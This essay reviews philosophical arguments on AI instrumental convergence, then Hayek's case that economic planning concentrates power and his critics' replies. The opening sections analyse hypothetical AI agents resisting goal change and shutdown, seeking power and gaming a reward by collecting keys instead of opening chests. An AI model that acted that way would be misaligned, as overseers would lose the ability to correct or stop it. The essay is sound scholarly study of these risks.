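The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler reject the usual argument for goal preservation. A painter, for example, might want a wall to be blue, which takes two days of work. Unless she presses a button on the first evening, she will wake up no longer caring about the wall. She doesn't press it. She worked towards her goal on the first day, and when she does no painting on the second, she isn't neglecting any goal of her own because she no longer has that one. Their "timing problem" is that she never seems to have a goal and fail to take the means to it at the same time.

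One could say the failure happens on the first evening, when she still wants a blue wall but gives up something she needs to get one. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that she can foresee that the wall will be left half-painted and discount this, because by then painting it will no longer be her goal.

Whether this answer works depends on what the painter wanted. If she wanted the wall to be blue, not pressing the button leads to a worse result by her present ranking, so she should press it. If she only wanted never to neglect a goal while she had it, she doesn't need the button. An expected-utility maximiser, as the formal papers use the term, is like the painter who wants a blue wall, because it applies one fixed ranking of outcomes to its whole future. The timing problem therefore doesn't affect those models, but it does show that they rest on an assumption about the form of the goal as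 well as about rationality. A ministry told to build houses instead of making steel would have reason to resist if its goal were to make steel, but not if its goal were to meet whatever target the cabinet sets.

Another way to build an agent without a reason to keep its goals is to have it score each day by whatever goal it has that day. That would probably be a mistake, because the agent could do best by giving itself a trivially easy goal. Southan, Ward and Semler don't assume agents of this kind. They say only that an agent wouldn't be instrumentally irrational to abandon a goal, and they allow that AI systems might preserve their goals for other reasons.

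### More than what?

Another objection is to the idea that resources "promote" almost any goal. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that if promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, we need a baseline to compare against. The obvious baselines all give wrong answers.

Suppose a job applicant will get the post provided he does nothing. If an act promotes a goal only when it improves on doing nothing, then doing nothing can't promote his goal, even though it guarantees him the job. We might instead compare each act with what he would do otherwise. But if a letter to either the head of department or the dean would get him the job, and he'd send one if he didn't send the other, then neither letter promotes his goal. A third option is to compare his chances after an act with his chances just before it. Suppose he now wants tenure.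 He will probably publish regularly, which would give him a 95 per cent chance, but he might publish less, so his overall chance is about 91 per cent. Publishing sporadically would give him a 75 per cent chance, so by this baseline it sets his goal back, even though it is far better than publishing nothing.

Sharadin argues that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with a specific alternative. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but that is dangerous only if an agent has to choose between those two options. An agent would be more worrying if it had reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources, but many goals give it no such reason. A person who wants a stick of gum does as well with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin compares the alarming version of the argument to a warning about a man who, whatever his goals, has more reason to eat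 people than to eat poison, which is a reason to avoid him only if he has nothing else to eat.

The gum example is slightly oversimplified, because an agent that cares only about getting the gum might use a spare million to guard against the small chance that the shop is closed. But if it already has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the gum, it can gain at most a tenth of a percentage point, and almost any added risk or delay would outweigh that.

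Goals with no natural end, such as calculating ever more digits of π, are harder for Sharadin's argument to handle. He replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are of this kind, and that even where extreme resources would be more useful to have, trying to get them is harder and can fail in worse ways than trying to get a moderate amount. The first reply works against Bostrom's general thesis but would offer little reassurance if developers mainly built agents with open-ended tasks. The second shows only that the result depends on the case. An agent might do better to gather moderate resources this year and use them to gather more next year.

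Sharadin also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. On this account, counting another grain of sand promotes the goal of counting all the sand on a beach, but getting richer doesn't promote a goal unless wealth is part of it. Buying a notebook to keep the tally doesn't promote the counting goal either, so the account leaves out ordinary means as well as dangerous ones. Sharadin notes that its supporters usually combine it with probability, which brings back the question of the baseline.

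### Catastrophe and three objections to the theorems

Thorstad disputes the larger claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He argues that an agent may have scruples, and that even an agent that seeks power may want far less than it would need to permanently disempower humanity.

One way to bridge the gap is to argue that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning they will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment could be harmless. For example, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that feasible gains in it could outweigh that harm.

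Thorstad doubts that ordinary training failures go that far. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible that gives every living person tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is reasonable evidence that a language model understands what its user means, but weak evidence about what the same model would do during a long task, because a system can describe the right action without choosing it. Thorstad also discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and went on to collect keys while ignoring the chests. He notes that such cases often involve very simple systems, and he expects broader training to leave less room for them.

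Thorstad then turns to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which concern options and shutdown, and makes three objections.

The theorems are meant to support the claim that agents will seek power over humanity, but Thorstad thinks they support only a claim about avoiding shutdown. In his view, that claim belongs at a later step in the argument. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't simply turn off an AI system that was trying to disempower humanity, but not why the system was trying to do so.

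The objection holds for catastrophe but not fully for shutdown. The theorems cover most reward functions in the model, not only those of agents that already want to take over, so whatever support they provide applies to ordinary agents too. An agent that prevents its operators from turning it off has taken some power from them, but it hasn't disempowered humanity. It might avoid shutdown by being too useful to turn off.

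Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. In the hall with six rooms and a shutdown state, shutdown had the highest reward in one case out of seven. If 94 connected dream rooms replace the shutdown state, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 94 cases out of 100.

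Thorstad offers Turner and colleagues two possible responses, both awkward for them. If they accept the prediction, developers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. If they instead say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents would do.

The theorem is about shuffled rewards, and it still gives the right answer for shuffled rewards in Dreamland. But the counting argument is weaker, because the count changes whenever someone describes one state as many. That argument infers what a real agent will probably do from what is true of most reward functions.

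Turner and colleagues could reply that we should count only differences that might matter to an agent's goal. For a goal such as curing patients or making steel, every state in Dreamland is about as good as being shut down, while staying active gives the agent some influence over the result. I see no flaw in this argument for shutdown avoidance, but it relies on what the agent cares about and no longer on the symmetry between states. The same reply answers Gallow's roulette case, where the extra rounds matter only to an agent that values them for their own sake.

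The last objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling the values it assigns to outcomes. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and might value the two outcomes at 1 and −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 means that three quarters of the ways to assign the four numbers favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

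This objection is right about counting, and Krakovna and Kramar partly answer it by shuffling only the rewards that training leaves open. The main disagreement is then over how much training leaves open. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to learn enough about morality to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Under the orthogonality thesis, however, a system could reach that conclusion without being motivated to act on it. Thorstad's example of robbing old ladies is persuasive partly because we already know a good deal about how people come to dislike doing that.

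### Power as a menu of lotteries

Tarsney thinks the idea behind the theorems is partly right. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries available to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. His only assumptions about the agent's goals are that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He derives five propositions from this.

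1. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more besides, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. Some agents have no use for the additions, and they choose by tossing a coin.
2. If the larger menu extends the smaller one in every direction, a random agent is almost certain to choose it. Whatever the agent likes, it can now shift a little more probability towards it.
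3. If the larger menu contains the smaller one only after we relabel the outcomes, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it, but may be no more likely. Suppose the single lottery on the small menu favours outcome A over B, both lotteries on the large menu favour B over A, and C is equally likely in all of them. The agent's choice then depends only on whether it prefers A or B.
4. If the relabelled small menu fits strictly inside the large one, the larger menu is again more likely than not to win, though it isn't certain to.
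5. No measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

The first two affect behaviour, though they may look trivial. An agent that gains from having more options will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get them. With some idealisation, the first two also cover survival, because a living agent can usually do nothing and face the same chances of each outcome as if it were dead. They cover free information too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney is less confident about money and computing power, which aren't useful for everything.

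Tarsney and Gallow disagree here about what counts as the same outcome. In Gallow's grand worlds, surviving and doing nothing is a different outcome from dying, so one menu never contains another and the first two propositions never apply. Tarsney admits that his conditions are hard to meet even without this difficulty, because most real choices close off some options.

The fifth proposition is easiest to see with three outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving an even chance of each of the other two. In the other, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, while a hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0.

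| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 |
| Hard to please (1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily pleased agent would eliminate the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent would boost the chance of the one good outcome as much as possible. Tarsney's assumptions are consistent with nearly all agents being easily pleased or nearly all being hard to please, so they don't determine which choice most agents would make. We therefore can't use them to identify which position is more powerful in a sense that predicts behaviour.

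More information about the agents would settle whether they should eliminate the worst outcome or boost the best one. Suppose the best outcome has utility 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m. Eliminating the worst then has an expected utility of (1 + m)/2, and boosting the best has 3/5 + m/5, so the agent should eliminate the worst whenever m is above 1/3. If each utility is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, m is above 1/3 two times in three. But this result depends on the choice of distribution, which for a real system would have to be based on facts about its training.

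### When the prize is nearly everything

Positions become easier to rank as the power they offer grows. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximiser with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome, so it cannot do better, whether it is easy or hard to please. Absolute power is probably impossible, but slightly less control lowers expected utility only slightly, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent with poor prospects might accept large sacrifices or risks to get it.

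This result concerns how attractive such a position is, but an agent still has to reach it. Tarsney says that power may not tempt an agent that already has very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a lot to seek it. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what agents will do in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from having absolute power and seeking more can rule out a quiet life.

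An agent might also be averse to seeking power itself. Thorstad gives the example of his own aversion to robbing banks. Tarsney accepts that if such an aversion were strong enough, agents would not be guaranteed to choose the option that leaves them more choices. He suspects that weaker tendencies toward power would remain, because an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. But developers who train a system to avoid taking control are trying to make aversion more likely, and Tarsney takes no position on how well they will succeed.

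He adds that an exact probability may not matter much for deciding whether to worry, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough. He would most like to calculate how often such an agent would try for power when it had only a limited chance of success and failure would have severe consequences. His propositions don't include the realistic distribution of goals and account of the risks that this calculation needs.

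## The case that planning for a single scheme of ends needs a single authority

The agents in the formal models start with a complete ranking of outcomes, but a society that wants to plan its economy has to create one. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Friedrich Hayek (1944) argued that power starts to concentrate at this step, because people who agree on having a plan but disagree about its purpose will hand the decision to officials, and eventually to a single leader, even if nobody wants power at the outset. However, according to the historian of economics Bruce Caldwell (2010), in *Hayek on Socialism and on the Welfare State*, almost all British intellectuals of the 1930s believed that a planned economy could coexist with democracy and personal freedom, and the Labour Party's conference endorsed nationalisation in 1942.

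### Wanting a plan without agreeing on one

"The general welfare" is a goal everyone can support, but it is too vague for a planner to use in deciding whether the next thousand tonnes of steel should go into cranes, ambulances or tanks. Hayek argues that to settle every such question, a planner needs a scale of values that ranks each need of each person. In a market, households and firms weigh their own needs against prices and never have to agree on such a scale. When the state owns the steel and everything made from it, somebody has to weigh those needs on everyone's behalf.

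A planner needs to rank only the options that come up, so Hayek's wording is too strong where it suggests that the scale has to be complete before planning starts. Later in the book he gives a better version, in which the planner discovers conflicts between needs one at a time and creates the scale by deciding them. Who decides then matters a great deal, because nobody can look up the answers in advance.

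Hayek's next premise is that people don't share such a ranking. In a free society they have had no reason to work out common views on cranes and tanks, so many have no view and the others disagree. Even a very generous person can know and care about only a tiny fraction of what other people need, so selfishness isn't the problem. This point is about values and is separate from his better-known argument that planners can't gather the scattered knowledge that prices reflect.

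A majority can therefore want a plan without agreeing on one. Hayek compares this to people committing to a journey together before deciding where to go. Suppose an assembly has three equal groups. One wants a plan for housing, one for arms and one for hospitals, and each would rather have no plan than pay for another group's. Every member favours planning, but each plan would be voted down two to one. Voting clause by clause doesn't help, because the parts have to fit together. If the assembly approved a tank factory but rejected the power station it needed, the factory would be wasted.

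### A voting cycle over housing, arms and hospitals

Now suppose each group would rather have any of the three plans than none. They rank the plans as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| City tenants | Housing | Arms | Hospitals |
| Border towns | Arms | Hospitals | Housing |
| Pensioners | Hospitals | Housing | Arms |

Housing beats arms because the tenants and the pensioners both rank it higher. Arms beats hospitals with the votes of the tenants and the border towns, and hospitals beats housing with the votes of the border towns and the pensioners. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each group's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

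Whoever sets the agenda can now decide the result. If the chair puts arms against hospitals first, arms wins and then loses to housing. If the chair starts with housing against arms, housing wins and then loses to hospitals. The plan held back until the last vote always wins, unless voters anticipate this, as the border towns might. When housing is last, a first-round vote for arms only helps housing, which they like least. They could vote for hospitals instead, and hospitals would then beat housing. A chair who expects such tactics can still get any result by holding back the plan that the chair's favourite would beat.

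A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no rule can solve the problem in general. In the form now standard, from the book's 1963 edition, his theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings into one ranking for the whole society. We might want such a rule to meet four conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual rankings and always produces a complete, consistent social ranking.
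- If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking puts that option higher.
- The social order of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- There is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else prefers.

With three or more options and at least two people, no rule meets all four.

Arrow's theorem strengthens Hayek's premise that a society has no shared ranking of ends. Hayek doubted that anyone has a complete ranking, but Arrow assumes that everyone has one and still finds no reliable way to combine them. Arrow also corrects Hayek's belief that assemblies would find majorities when they had only a few alternatives, since three are enough to cause a cycle.

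Hayek's own example, however, is a different kind of failure and doesn't need Arrow's theorem. When each group prefers no plan to its rivals' plans, majority voting gives a consistent result, which is no plan. If majority preferences form a cycle, an assembly can instead end up with any of the three plans, depending on the order in which the chair puts them to a vote.

The theorem also does not prove that planning needs a dictator, which in Arrow's sense is a person whose preferences always prevail in the social ranking. A society can avoid having one by giving up a different condition. It could, for example, award two points for each first choice and one for each second. All three plans in the example above would then tie on three points, but if the groups were unequal in size there would usually be a winner. However, adding a fourth plan, even one with no chance of winning, could change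 the order of the other three. Cycles may also be rare. If three voters each ranked three options at random, the chance of a cycle would be 1 in 18, although it rises with the number of options. A planner who could measure how much each group stood to gain could add up the gains, but Hayek denies that anyone can measure the welfare of millions on a single scale.

### Whether the problem is special to planning

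Arrow's theorem applies to all collective choices, including the choice of a budget by a government that leaves most of the economy alone. So Hayek's defenders have to explain why the difficulty the theorem raises should count against planning in particular.

One answer is that people can decide fewer things together. If families rent or buy their own homes, no assembly has to rank one family's extra bedroom against another's. Hayek wanted the state to act only where substantial agreement exists. But even his state has to divide money between arms and hospitals, and its property laws are collective choices too, so his approach reduces the number of collective decisions without eliminating them.

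Whether majority cycles can arise also depends on the type of choice. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that they disappear if the options lie along one scale and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. A choice about the size of a single budget can meet these conditions, but a choice about how to divide a fixed stock among several purposes does not. Suppose our three groups start with 30 tonnes of steel each. The tenants and the border towns could vote to take 45 tonnes each and leave the pensioners none. The pensioners could then offer the tenants 60 and keep 30, leaving the border towns none. Some majority can always improve its position in this way, and a comprehensive plan consists largely of such divisions.

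James Buchanan, another economist, pointed out in 1954 that cycles have an advantage, because they stop any one majority from imposing its will permanently. A government that favours housing this year and hospitals next year can tolerate a cycle. A planner with a half-built steelworks has much more to lose from a change of majority. This is probably the best reason to think that disagreement is a greater problem for planning than for ordinary politics. The risk of such losses gives planners a motive to settle the order of ends for years at a time and prevent the next vote from changing it.

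### From experts to a single authority

When an assembly can't agree on a plan, Hayek expects it to pass the decision to experts. He accepts delegation when parliament has agreed on the aim and leaves officials only the details, because it can then supervise them. He notes that changes to civil law are just as technical as economic plans, yet nobody proposes leaving those changes to experts, because parliament can agree on general rules. Planning officials, by contrast, have to choose between people's needs case by case, at their own discretion.

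Delegating to several boards creates a further problem, since separate plans for railways, housing and steel won't necessarily form one consistent plan. Hayek predicts growing demands to give the government, or one person, the power to combine them. Parliament could still complain and correct some abuses, but it would have to accept or reject the plan as a whole, and no majority would agree on an alternative. Elections would also become an obstacle. Hayek quotes Harold Laski, a political scientist and Labour supporter, who asked in 1932 whether a Labour government moving to socialism could risk letting the next general election overturn its measures.

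The claim that deadlock leads to delegation is weaker than the earlier steps in the argument. An assembly that can't agree on a comprehensive plan could settle for a smaller one, trade votes, or give up. Democratic planners also replied that an assembly could set broad priorities and divide the remaining decisions among accountable bodies.

If one authority does take over, Hayek's case that it will dominate people is strong. A worker turned away by one employer can try another, unless the state is the only employer. The authority can also keep people out of a trade without assigning jobs, by fixing the pay. Some socialists said that a central board would have no more power than all the private boards of directors combined. Hayek answers that competing directors can't use their power jointly, so putting it in one body creates a power over people that nobody had before. He adds that an elected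 authority's power can still be arbitrary, because that depends on the power's limits, not its source. Pettit's account of domination has a similar implication, because voters who can replace a planner every five years may have no check on what the planner does to them in between.

### Why dissent gets in the way

A plan depends on many people working hard at tasks they didn't choose. Hayek argues that planners will therefore want them to believe in the plan's goals and in the factual claims behind it. Since many of the planner's values appear only in particular decisions, an attack on any decision can look like an attack on the whole plan. He quotes the socialist writers Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who reported that in Soviet enterprises any public doubt about a plan's success counted as disloyalty while the work was in progress, because it might discourage other workers.

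This resembles Bostrom's point that an agent has a reason to protect its goal from change, though here the threat comes from other people's opinions. Yet a planner who wants the steelworks to succeed also has a reason to hear that its foundations are cracking. Hayek's argument holds only if planners value morale or their own positions more than accurate reports. That seems most likely when a failure would discredit the people in charge.

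### Why the worst get on top

The last step in the argument concerns who ends up in office. In the chapter "Why the Worst Get on Top", Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* describes a public that has lost patience with parliament and wants a leader who can get things done. Such a leader needs a large, disciplined group of supporters with the same values, and Hayek gives three reasons to expect the wrong people in it. First, more educated people tend to differ more in their values, so a large group with uniform values will have lower standards. Second, the leader can enlarge the group with gullible people, who accept whatever they hear often enough. Third, people agree more easily on hating an enemy than on any positive task.

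Selection continues inside the government. A regime that forces people to follow a plan needs informers, censors and camp guards. People with scruples avoid these jobs or do them badly, while those willing to do them get promoted. Hayek quotes the economist Frank Knight, who thought that a person who disliked power was about as likely to run a collectivist state as a tender-hearted person was to become whipping-master on a slave plantation.

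This second argument is more convincing because it doesn't depend on Hayek's unsupported view of what education does to people's values. It also bears on Thorstad's example of refusing to rob a bank. Scruples may hold back most individuals, but a job that requires cruelty will tend to go to people without scruples. The argument assumes that the plan already relies on coercion, and it applies less to an official who decides where to put clinics.

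### Popper on blueprints and learning

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasts two ways of reforming a society. A utopian engineer decides what the ideal society looks like, draws up a blueprint for all of it, and treats every practical step as a means to that end. A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst existing evils and tries to remove them one at a time. Popper's examples of piecemeal reform include unemployment insurance and budgets designed to prevent depressions, so he had no general objection to an active state.

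Like Hayek, he thought that rebuilding a whole society would require strong central rule by a few people and would probably lead to dictatorship. He argued that even a benevolent dictator would struggle to find out whether the reforms were working. Reconstruction on that scale upsets many people, so the dictator has to ignore many complaints, and people who fear the authorities will keep quiet anyway. When everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. By contrast, a town that tries a new kind of clinic can compare it with the old ones and close it if it fails.

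Popper also points out that the work would outlast the people who began it. If their successors had a different ideal, the earlier sacrifices would have been for nothing. A utopian planner therefore has a reason to bind future leaders as well as present opponents. Since Popper thinks there is no scientific way to settle which ideal is right, he expects rival utopians to resort to force.

Popper adds these arguments about learning and succession to Hayek's. They would apply even if everybody agreed on the blueprint at the start, because people could change their minds or find that it didn't work. Both writers believe that people agree more easily on what they oppose than on what they want. Popper thinks this makes reform possible, because people who disagree about the ideal society can still unite against hunger or disease, but Hayek worries that a demagogue will unite them against a minority.

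The main difficulty for Popper is that some institutions depend on one another, so changing one at a time may fail. Land reform, for example, may achieve little if farmers can't borrow money or get their crops to market. A reformer then has to change several things together, and learns less about the effect of each change.

### Berlin on the price of harmony

Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas, was more interested in why decent people would accept the harm done by such a project. In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he blames much political killing on the belief that all good things must ultimately form one harmonious whole. He develops the point in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), arguing that someone who sincerely believed they could make humanity just and happy forever would think any sacrifice justified.

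Suppose a planner who maximises expected utility gives a programme a one per cent chance of bringing lasting harmony to ten billion future people, and counts each of those lives as equal in value to one life lost in carrying it out. The expected gain is 100 million lives, so the programme appears worthwhile as long as it kills fewer people than that. Including later generations raises the limit.

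Berlin rejects the calculation because he thinks its goal is impossible. Liberty conflicts with equality, and mercy with justice, so any society has to give up some of one to get more of the other. If so, the probability of a society in which people have all of them in full is zero.

This supplies a motive that Hayek's argument lacks. A planner who wants more houses can decide they aren't worth it if the plan turns out to require secret police, but one who expects permanent harmony has a reason to continue. Berlin's argument applies only to people who hold that belief, though, and many planning ministries have had much more ordinary aims. His claim that values conflict doesn't by itself support freedom either. If there is no correct balance between liberty and equality, a ruler could use that as an excuse to impose his own.

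### Prediction, tendency or warning

Scholars disagree about how strong a claim Hayek was making. Farrant and McPhail (2010), in *Does F.A. Hayek's Road to Serfdom Deserve to Make a Comeback?*, take him to hold that even the American welfare state would lead to totalitarian government, and they object that it hasn't. Paul Samuelson made a similar objection in 1964, noting that Scandinavia appeared to have more political freedom than the United States. Caldwell replies that *The Road to Serfdom* is about state ownership of the means of production, and that Hayek turned to the welfare state only in later work, where he described a much slower loss of liberty.

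The book has passages that support each side. Hayek says that the state can guarantee everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing without endangering freedom, and he supports social insurance against sickness and accidents. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that any welfare state leads to tyranny. But he also says that a government can control nearly the whole economy indirectly without owning all of it, and gives the example of Germany in 1928, where the authorities controlled the use of 53 per cent of national income. The blog post *Stopping points on road to serfdom* (2010) credits Farrant and McPhail with showing that he meant his thesis to apply to more than full command planning, and they seem to be right on this narrower point.

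Hayek denies in the book's introduction that the developments he fears are inevitable, since otherwise "there would be no point in writing this". Yet he also writes that a democracy dominated by a collectivist creed will "inevitably destroy itself". The two statements are consistent if he means that a country can choose whether to plan comprehensively, but can't keep both the plan and its democracy. In his 2010 paper, Caldwell reads the argument against full socialism in roughly this way. He points out that no democracy has voted in such a system, so there has been no direct test. He thinks life in the Soviet Union, Cuba and North Korea fits Hayek's description, but these countries can't show that planning destroys a working democracy. More recently, on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Caldwell called the book's argument a warning about concentrated power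 and denied that it predicts where a little planning leads.

Farrant also objects that if British planners preferred liberty to totalitarianism, they would have abandoned planning before a demagogue could take over (summarised in the blog post *Caldwell vs Farrant round two*, 2011). Hayek allows for this, since he says that a democratic statesman who sets out to plan economic life will soon have to assume dictatorial powers or abandon the plan. His argument therefore needs a reason why enough people would choose dictatorship. One possible reason is the belief in final harmony that Berlin describes. Another is that voters might replace a hesitant planner with a ruthless one.

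Those who read Hayek's book as a warning would count a retreat from planning as a success. The working paper *The Road to Serfdom Revisited* presents the book as a critique of the British socialists' programme on its own terms, and Hayek himself hoped that people would draw back once they saw where planning led. But this reading makes the argument difficult to disprove, because both a country that gives up planning and one that becomes a dictatorship can be counted in its favour. The clearest evidence against Hayek would be a country that kept a comprehensive plan for many years while its citizens remained free to criticise the planners and vote them out.

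## The case that planning can stay divided and accountable

Many of the British planners Hayek was answering feared unchecked power as much as he did, but they expected it to come from big business. Benzecry, Jensen and Smith (2025), in *The Socialists' Hypotheses and The Road to Serfdom*, find that these writers largely agreed that capitalism would inevitably concentrate industry in a few firms, whose wealth would buy political power, and that only public control of key industries could protect democracy from them. The planners thought regulation wouldn't be enough, because the firms would lobby the regulators.

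Several of these writers also worried about the dangers of planning itself. William Beveridge, who supported public ownership in some fields but not complete socialism, said in 1936 that it might seem impossible to create a government capable of socialism without risking essential liberties. He thought a less efficient system might be better if fools and knaves couldn't misuse it. The defenders of planning therefore had to design institutions that could plan and still answer to the public. Understanding Society's *Democratic socialism in the 1930s* (2022) describes this effort as an unresolved struggle.

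### Choosing a few priorities

The social scientist Barbara Wootton replied to Hayek in *Freedom under Planning* (1945). According to a review in The Harvard Crimson's *The Bookshelf*, she defined freedom as the ability to do what you want, and planning as a public authority's conscious choice of economic priorities. A government can plan in this sense without ranking every need, for example by putting jobs and housing first and leaving most other things alone.

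Wootton asked whether planning had to restrict each of the main freedoms. She thought most civil and cultural freedoms could survive intact. A government that wants more houses doesn't need to censor novels or imprison people without trial. Consumers can still spend their money as they like on whatever is in the shops, though they have less say over what gets produced. Workers can still choose their jobs if planners attract them with better pay instead of giving them orders.

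Hayek denied that economic life could be separated from the rest in this way. *Hayek versus Keynes* (Skidelsky 2006) explains that he thought a planner who controls the means to our ends will in effect choose the ends for us. A newspaper can be legally free and still close because a ministry won't supply it with paper. But this objection is strongest against a state that owns everything, and Wootton didn't think planning required such a state. Benzecry and colleagues count her among the socialists who would have kept some private ownership to protect democratic freedom, with planners giving directives to the owners. If a newspaper can buy paper from several independent mills, a hostile minister can't close it just by refusing to supply it.

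Her position is harder to defend on pay. *The Bookshelf* identifies collective bargaining as the point of sharpest economic conflict, because planning production means planning wages. Suppose a plan needs more miners, so the government raises their pay to 120 while factory workers earn 100. If the factory unions then win 120 as well, mining no longer pays more. The government can raise miners' pay again and risk inflation, or it can interfere in bargaining by persuading the unions to hold back or limiting what they may win. To avoid both, it has to accept less coal.

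### Planning under parliament

Evan Durbin, an economist who taught alongside Hayek at the London School of Economics and became a Labour MP in 1945, thought Hayek had misunderstood what planning meant. In his reply, published in the *Economic Journal* that year, Durbin said that by planning he meant a method of administration rather than a rigid production programme. Under this method, a public body makes decisions for a whole industry and considers their wider effects. It can change its targets when costs rise or consumers want something else.

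Durbin's political safeguard was toleration. In *The Politics of Democratic Socialism* (1940), he argued that how groups settle their disagreements matters more than what they disagree about, because settling them by force leads to civil war and persecution. He thought people must be free to choose and oppose their government, and rival parties must trust one another not to persecute the losers. He therefore wanted socialists to begin with a few basic industries and the financial sector, to avoid provoking their opponents into using force. Spartacus Educational's *Evan Durbin* quotes the politician Edmund Dell, who described this as socialism through cautious measures over more than one parliament.

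However, a gradual plan can still have a goal that isn't open to correction. Labour's 1934 programme said there was "no half-way house" between a society based on private ownership and one based on public ownership. Hugh Dalton, later Labour's chancellor, wanted public ownership to replace private ownership in a steadily growing part of the economy. If voters could choose only the pace of this change, the goal would remain fixed. Durbin's version avoids this problem insofar as he would have let a new majority stop or reverse the programme.

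*Problems of 'Socialist Planning'* (Brooke, 1991) describes how the postwar Labour government abandoned central planning, so Durbin's approach never had a long trial. Durbin later acknowledged that Hayek could point out that the government had restored some power to direct labour in 1947, but he thought the survival and extension of political democracy over the same period supported his own side.

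### Keynes's question about the line

John Maynard Keynes, the economist best known for advocating government spending to fight unemployment, wrote to Hayek on 28 June 1944 that he agreed "morally and philosophically" with virtually all of *The Road to Serfdom*. His main criticism was that Hayek accepted some state action, and so had to draw a line somewhere, but never explained where. Keynes argued that if any step towards planning eventually led to disaster, Hayek's own proposals would too.

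This is a good objection to the claim that any planning leads to tyranny, but a weaker one to the claim that comprehensive planning does. Hayek also had a rough test for acceptable state action, which was that the state should act through general rules announced in advance and shouldn't direct resources to particular uses. Skidelsky replies that general rules, such as conscription and incomes policies, can also be highly coercive.

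In 1940, when wartime spending threatened to cause inflation, Keynes proposed that the government hold back part of people's income and return it after the war. A worker who earned £5 a week might have £1 deferred and spend the other £4 on anything he liked. The government would control total spending but leave individual purchases alone, and Keynes thought this separated a free economy from a totalitarian one. The wartime government adopted only part of the scheme and relied more on rationing and the allocation of manpower.

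In his 1944 letter to Hayek, Keynes wanted more planning and thought moderate planning would be safe if leaders and followers shared Hayek's moral position. Backhouse and Bateman, in *Keynes Praising Hayek*, read him as relying on people with liberal values to protect freedom, whereas Hayek thought those values were in serious danger. Keynes himself complained that an important section of planners wished to serve "not God but the devil" (*Keynes's letter to Hayek in 1944*, 2013), but he didn't explain how to keep such people out of office.

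Skidelsky adds that a community's good values may not last if its government keeps doing dangerous things, because people can forget why those things are dangerous. But Keynes could reply that doing nothing also threatens those values, since a government that let mass unemployment continue might destroy its citizens' faith in liberal institutions. Skidelsky thinks Hitler would probably never have come to power without the Depression.

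### Mannheim and planned areas of freedom

In his posthumous book *Freedom, power & democratic planning* (1950), the sociologist Karl Mannheim doubted that society could still be left unplanned. He thought mass propaganda, modern schooling and large bureaucracies already gave small groups great influence over everyone else, so the practical question was whether citizens would control the planning.

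Mannheim used "planning for freedom" to mean controlling certain key positions in society and deliberately protecting other areas from control. A government might direct investment, for example, but guarantee that universities and local associations could run themselves. Parliament would supervise the planners, and citizens would share a core of basic values while disagreeing about much else.

The difficulty is how citizens would come to share those values. If the planners also run the schools, they can help create the consent that is supposed to limit them. Other supporters of planning openly wanted to change people's outlook. Benzecry and colleagues quote the writer Lewis Mumford's support for "widespread educational re-orientation" and describe a proposal to extend planning to art, recreation and religion. Mannheim's protected areas would work only if people outside the planning authority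 could defend them.

### Lindblom and decisions in small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought people could often agree on a policy without agreeing on values. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he argued that officials dealing with complex problems can't list all their goals, rank them, and compare every possible policy. Instead, they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one, and try again when they see the results.

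An official using this method might only have to decide whether 100 more houses are worth 500 fewer tonnes of steel this year. She doesn't need to know how much housing matters in general compared with steel, and her answer could be different next year, when there are more houses. Lindblom also observed that people with different aims can support the same measure. In his example, American liberals backed an extension of old-age insurance to strengthen welfare programmes, while conservatives backed it to reduce union demands for private pensions.

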